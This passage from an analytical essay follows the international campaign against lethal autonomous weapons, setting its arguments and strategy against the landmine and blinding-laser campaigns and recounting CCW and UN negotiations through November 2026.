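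Her other main argument concerns accountability. In Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, a 2015 interview, she imagined a drone that takes off, decides by itself that a room full of people is a target, and blows it up. She asked whether the programmer or the manufacturer would be to blame, and pointed out that no court could try the drone. The launch statement adds that the commander might also be responsible. It argues that if none of them is clearly liable, they have less reason to protect civilians, and victims never see anyone punished.

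One objection to Williams's argument is that the commander who launches a weapon should answer for it. She came close to saying so in the same interview, when she named the commander as the person who controls a swarm of armed drones until release. Her argument therefore depends on what happens after release, because it is harder to hold commanders guilty of a crime if they could not have foreseen what the machine would attack.

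Goose started from the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage. He argued that engineers would have to equip a robot in advance with sensors and "an algorithm of choices", and that these could not replace human judgement on a changing battlefield. He doubted that human override would be much of a safeguard, because people seldom overrule a machine. He also separated the issue from drones. Human Rights Watch had criticised how the Obama administration used drones, whereas his objection to killer robots was to "the nature of the weapon".

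Carpenter thought the focus on protecting civilians was well chosen, since lawyers and armed forces already accepted it. One reader of her post, who wanted to stop robotic warfare himself, disagreed. He complained that the report was full of "unsupported assertions about what machines can't do", and predicted that campaigners would get stuck in debates about the limits of AI. Carpenter answered that campaigners choose the arguments most likely to work on their audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate tied it to human rights and humanitarian law.

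Sharkey said in a clip on the same programme that nothing in AI could tell a girl holding out an ice cream from someone aiming a rifle. The reader had a point, because image recognition has since improved so much that this example no longer helps the case. Judging whether an attack is proportionate remains much harder, and Williams's moral objection does not depend on how well the machines perform.

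Goose appealed to public conscience and human rights as well as the laws of war. At the launch, he called the weapons "repugnant to the public conscience", as quoted in RTTNews' *Global Campaign To Stop "Killer Robots" Launched*. The phrase echoes the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war that appeals to public conscience where no specific rule applies. In May 2014 he based his argument on the right to life and human dignity, which also apply in peacetime, and asked governments to reject the weapons "for any purpose", including policing. In 2015 he wrote an essay arguing for a ban. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who believes that robotic weapons could spare civilians by reducing human error, answered it in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine.

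Wareham told Collective 20 that any one of the concerns would be a reason to hesitate, and that together they made a compelling argument for "regulation", a milder word than her coalition usually used. She was more specific than the other two about which weapons she meant. Existing defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, were not the campaign's target. It was concerned about a South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North, and about the Harpy and Harop, Israeli munitions that circle an area before they strike. She also thought a state developing such a weapon should have to explain how a person would control it and why a treaty should exempt it, as she said had happened in earlier negotiations.

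### Since 2021

Wareham coordinated the campaign until March 2021, according to Human Rights Watch, and stayed on as the organisation's advocacy director for arms. Goose headed the Arms Division from 2002 until April 2024, then became arms campaigns director in a new division that also covers crises and conflict. Wareham became that division's deputy director, in charge of its arms programme. By 2026 Human Rights Watch listed her as a former deputy director and listed no new position for her.

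The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has an executive director from outside the landmine network, Nicole van Rooijen. She works from Geneva and was previously head of protection for Asia and the Pacific at the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to the coalition's *Introducing our new Executive Director*, she started in January 2025 and is responsible for the campaign's overall strategy and operations.

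Goose is still listed as arms campaigns director at Human Rights Watch. Williams remains one of the laureates of the Nobel Women's Initiative. In a 2021 interview reported by Common Dreams (2021), she described killer robots as a marriage of "artificial intelligence and weapons of war" and said the money should go to people's needs instead of to arms producers.

Human Rights Watch continues to press for a treaty. On 12 November 2026, a week before states met in Geneva to review the CCW, the group's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act there would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

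## Does the landmine method suit autonomous weapons?

The landmine method suits autonomous weapons only in part. The campaign has used it to build a large coalition and win the support of most governments, as the landmine campaign did. But nobody could point to victims of autonomous weapons when the campaign began, the weapons are hard to define, and the strongest armies want them far more than they wanted mines. In 1996 Canada invited other governments to finish a landmine treaty outside the CCW, and no government has done the same for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, twelve years after the CCW took up the subject, its members still would not agree to open negotiations.

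*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer 2020), by two political scientists in Germany, is the most detailed comparison of the campaign with the successful efforts against landmines and blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer called the campaign's strategy "suboptimal" and thought it copied earlier campaigns too closely. Both are sympathetic to the campaign. They want binding rules, and Frank Sauer belongs to ICRAC, the academics' group that co-founded it.

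Rosert and Sauer examined how a campaign describes the problem, whom it recruits and puts under pressure, and which forum it uses. The description works best as a simple, emotional message tied to a rule governments already accept. Campaigners can use an existing forum, try to change its rules or take the issue elsewhere. Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign against killer robots recruited and lobbied well, but found weaknesses in its message and its choice of forum.

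Both of their comparison cases succeeded, so the study cannot show whether failed campaigns had the same features. The authors also acknowledge that they cannot rank the components by importance. Their specific observations about autonomous weapons are more useful, because several can be checked against events since 2020.

### How the weapons differ

Landmine campaigners had casualty figures and pictures of victims, but in 2020 campaigners against autonomous weapons had neither. Even in November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists as saying that only in select instances had armies used drones able to strike independently. Drones have killed many civilians in Ukraine and Sudan, but that does not show that software chose the targets. A missing foot suggests a mine, while a blast injury looks the same whether a person or software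 chose the target.

A landmine is a kind of weapon, whereas autonomy is a function. Rosert and Sauer explain that armies will soon be able to add it to almost any weapon, use it for some tasks and not others, and vary its degree. CCW members have largely converged on defining autonomy by function, as campaigners do. But this definition doesn't establish which weapons are unacceptable. It also covers some defences against incoming missiles and rockets, and Wareham said the campaign did not want to ban those defences.

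Defining the weapon by function also makes compliance harder to check. Landmine Monitor's researchers could report mines in the ground and stockpiles awaiting destruction. An autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely operated one, and outsiders will rarely see the software. Independent monitoring, the part of the method that Wareham did most to build, would therefore be much harder to repeat.

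The landmine campaign's legal argument also fits autonomous weapons imperfectly. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and campaigners said the same of autonomous weapons, but Rosert and Sauer warned that better technology might make this argument obsolete. They recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity because it reduces a person to an object, however accurate the machine is. Williams and Goose were already making this case, so Rosert and Sauer were recommending a change of emphasis.

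A government that believes machines will kill fewer civilians can answer the dignity argument by saying that civilians care more about surviving than about who chose the target. Russia came close to this argument at the CCW in July 2022, when it said that autonomous weapons cannot "panic" as people do. Cuba replied that panic might be a good quality, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022).

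Armies valued landmines too, and campaigners had to publish studies suggesting that mines had little effect on how wars ended. Such studies would be difficult to produce for autonomous weapons, which advocates expect to need fewer people, keep working without a communications link and react faster than any operator. The war in Ukraine has made these advantages more attractive. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Hegseth calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Hegseth meant drones in general, but an army whose drones lose contact when the enemy jams them has a reason to want ones that can finish an attack alone.

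Rosert and Sauer's other concern was leadership. Canada had led on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, but in 2020 both were fairly quiet about autonomous weapons, and only 30 states supported a ban. Research on how international rules spread suggests that about a third of all states, including influential ones, must back a new rule before the rest follow. More than 160 states now vote for resolutions on the subject, so the number of supporters is no longer the main obstacle. But voting for a resolution is much easier for a government than hosting a treaty conference that the United States and Russia oppose.

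### The precedent of blinding lasers

When critics object that few armies have used autonomous weapons, campaigners can point to blinding lasers, which the CCW banned in 1995 before they were in general use. Goose took part in that effort. Rosert and Sauer judge that Human Rights Watch was crucial in drawing attention to blinding lasers, by presenting them as a human rights issue.

They also describe conditions that don't exist for autonomous weapons. Everyone could imagine being blinded. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and quietly persuaded governments. The United States first opposed a ban, then led support for it and got the narrow text it wanted, which covers weapons designed to blind permanently but not blinding as a method of war.

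In *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (World Politics Review), written after the CCW's December 2021 review conference, Carpenter gives Russia and the Soviet Union much of the credit for earlier pre-emptive bans. The two accounts differ on which great power mattered, but in both a great power wanted the ban. Neither the United States nor Russia wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, so although the laser protocol shows that states can ban a weapon early, it gives little reason to expect the CCW to do it again.

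### From a ban to prohibitions and regulations

In 2013 the campaign asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer proposed that a treaty should instead require meaningful human control, so that a person keeps real judgement over the choice of targets and the use of force. Lawyers call this a positive obligation because it sets out what states must do. The treaty would not have to define a forbidden class of weapon, but negotiators would have to decide how much control is "meaningful". Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that the term, which the campaign group Article 36 introduced, is "still quite fuzzy".

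The campaign began moving this way before Rosert and Sauer published. Its 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty already included a positive obligation. By 2022 Human Rights Watch was asking for a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people, and regulate all the others to keep them under such control. The International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended a similar combination in May 2021.

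There were probably two reasons for the change. Carpenter reports that activists disagreed over whether to oppose all autonomous weapons or only those that target people, and the new formula gave each side part of what it wanted. It also matched what governments would accept. By July 2022, most CCW members backed some mix of prohibitions and regulations, and Italy said such a mix would preserve human control without holding back technology.

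The campaign's new demand is for a treaty that would regulate most autonomous weapons. This suits the weapons better than a plain ban would, but it is easier to weaken because it leaves far more wording to bargain over. In the 1997 landmine negotiations in Oslo, where the demand was a plain ban, campaigners could recognise an exception as soon as the Americans asked for one.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

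The CCW held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and set up a formal expert group, which first met in 2017. At the December 2021 review conference, most members wanted a binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed. The conference told the group only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In March 2022, Russia held up a five-day meeting for two days by refusing to accept the agenda, saying sanctions had kept its representatives from travelling.

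No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Russia, Belarus and North Korea), with 15 abstentions. Informal consultations followed in New York in May 2025, but some states opposed a second round and the Assembly did not convene one for 2026. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to ask CCW members to finish discussing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, counts this as progress.

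The Assembly's disarmament committee went further on 29 October 2026, voting 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that the United States and Israel joined the three opponents of 2024. These votes show that few governments openly oppose a treaty, but the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 also sent the matter back to the CCW, the one forum where those few can block it.

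Before the November review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 2028 instead. Stop Killer Robots wanted a strict one-year deadline and said states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources".

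Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, and delegates worked informally all week. Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter comes from the pro-treaty group Lex International, describes the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026). A clear majority backed the 2028 proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". Under that draft, an agreement would mainly clarify or codify existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary".

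The majority kept making concessions. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. Negotiators told NPR's Imogen Foulkes that it was better than nothing. An "instrument" is slightly more definite than the "possible measures" of 2021, and the work now has an end date. But the mandate uses the same verb as it did five years earlier, states still have a veto, and the eventual rules may be optional. By the standard Stop Killer Robots set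 in October, states should have turned the mandate down.

### Why campaigners stayed in the CCW

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference. The campaign against killer robots has been through three review conferences, in 2016, 2021 and 2026, without securing negotiations.

Carpenter argues in World Politics Review that campaigners never expected to persuade the states with a veto. They used the CCW to meet sympathetic diplomats, learn the opposing arguments and recruit governments for a treaty negotiated elsewhere. On this view, a failed conference helps the campaign because it frustrates the majority and makes the blocking states look bad. She adds that the pandemic disrupted the informal contacts that such recruiting depends on, and that the speculative nature of the harm and disputes over the campaign's message slowed recruiting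 further.

This fits the campaign's gains in the General Assembly. But it makes every failure look like part of a plan, and Carpenter's own forecast was wrong. She was certain that when governments next met about a killer robot treaty, "it won't be in Geneva". They met there again in March 2022. A simpler explanation is that only governments can hold a treaty conference, and the campaign, as she says in the same article, still needed a state willing to host and pay for separate talks.

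The campaigners had been talking about leaving the CCW for years. Wareham has pointed out that states can negotiate a treaty outside the UN. In April 2019, at the end of a CCW meeting, she said the campaign would look for the "political leadership that we need to lead us forward". In *PART II*, the second part of an article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, Williams predicted that states would negotiate the treaty outside the UN unless the CCW changed course dramatically. She thought consensus would never produce meaningful action. In the meantime she wanted national moratoriums and bans, which had helped build momentum for earlier treaties.

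Human Rights Watch made the full case in a 2022 report. It blamed the CCW's failure on a lack of shared purpose and deadlines, decisions by consensus, and attempts to exclude civil society. That July, Russia and India had interrupted an NGO while it was commenting on a draft, and other states, including the United States, had defended its right to speak. Human Rights Watch proposed either an independent conference, as for landmines and cluster munitions, or talks begun by the General Assembly, like those that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. States would decide by majority vote in either case.

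Rosert and Sauer had advised against leaving the CCW while the campaign had too few supporters and no leading state. They wanted campaigners to press for majority voting there, since the convention does not strictly require consensus. This would spare them from organizing a separate conference. But CCW states could not formally adopt their agenda in 2026, so they are unlikely to agree to let the majority overrule Russia. Even if they did, states that disliked a new protocol could decline to join it.

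Any treaty the majority negotiates is therefore likely to begin without the main developers of the weapons. Carpenter argues that such treaties still change how states that don't join behave, and for many years the American record on landmines supported this. Influencing those states would be harder with autonomous weapons, because they want these weapons more than they wanted landmines and could more easily hide what they were doing.

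### The 2026 Harvard guide and what has followed

The International Human Rights Clinic published its guide in May 2026, after the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty. Its lead author, Bonnie Docherty, also wrote *Losing Humanity*. She and a student interviewed fourteen campaigners, though not Williams, Goose or Wareham. The guide keeps the method's humanitarian purpose, its coalitions and its reliance on international law, but revises how campaigners should argue and whom they should try to persuade.

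The guide says campaigners should now connect their aims to national security as well as to civilian suffering, for example by arguing that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. This is a notable change for a movement whose members used to say they did not do arms control. The argument is weak where governments most need convincing, because a ban keeps a weapon from an enemy only if the enemy obeys it.

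The advice on audiences is more persuasive. Campaigners have concentrated on diplomats in Geneva and New York, but ministers at home make the decisions. Alma Taslidžan works for Humanity & Inclusion, which helped found the ICBL under its earlier name, Handicap International. She told the interviewers that campaigners should "speak less in Geneva and more in Nairobi and Brussels and DC". This is partly a return to the approach of the 1990s, when each member of the ICBL lobbied its own government. The guide also recommends regional meetings, and credits those in Costa Rica, the Philippines and Trinidad and Tobago with strengthening support for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

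Since the November conference, several supporters of a treaty have said that the next step lies outside the CCW. Løvold concluded that serious states will now have to pursue protections against autonomous weapons "elsewhere". Paul Hannon, the retired head of Mines Action Canada, replied that a treaty was still possible, but not through the CCW.

Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more cautious. He told Deen that a separate process like the one Norway led on cluster munitions would depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority is willing to act if it produces little. By early December 2026, no state appeared to have publicly offered to host such a process.
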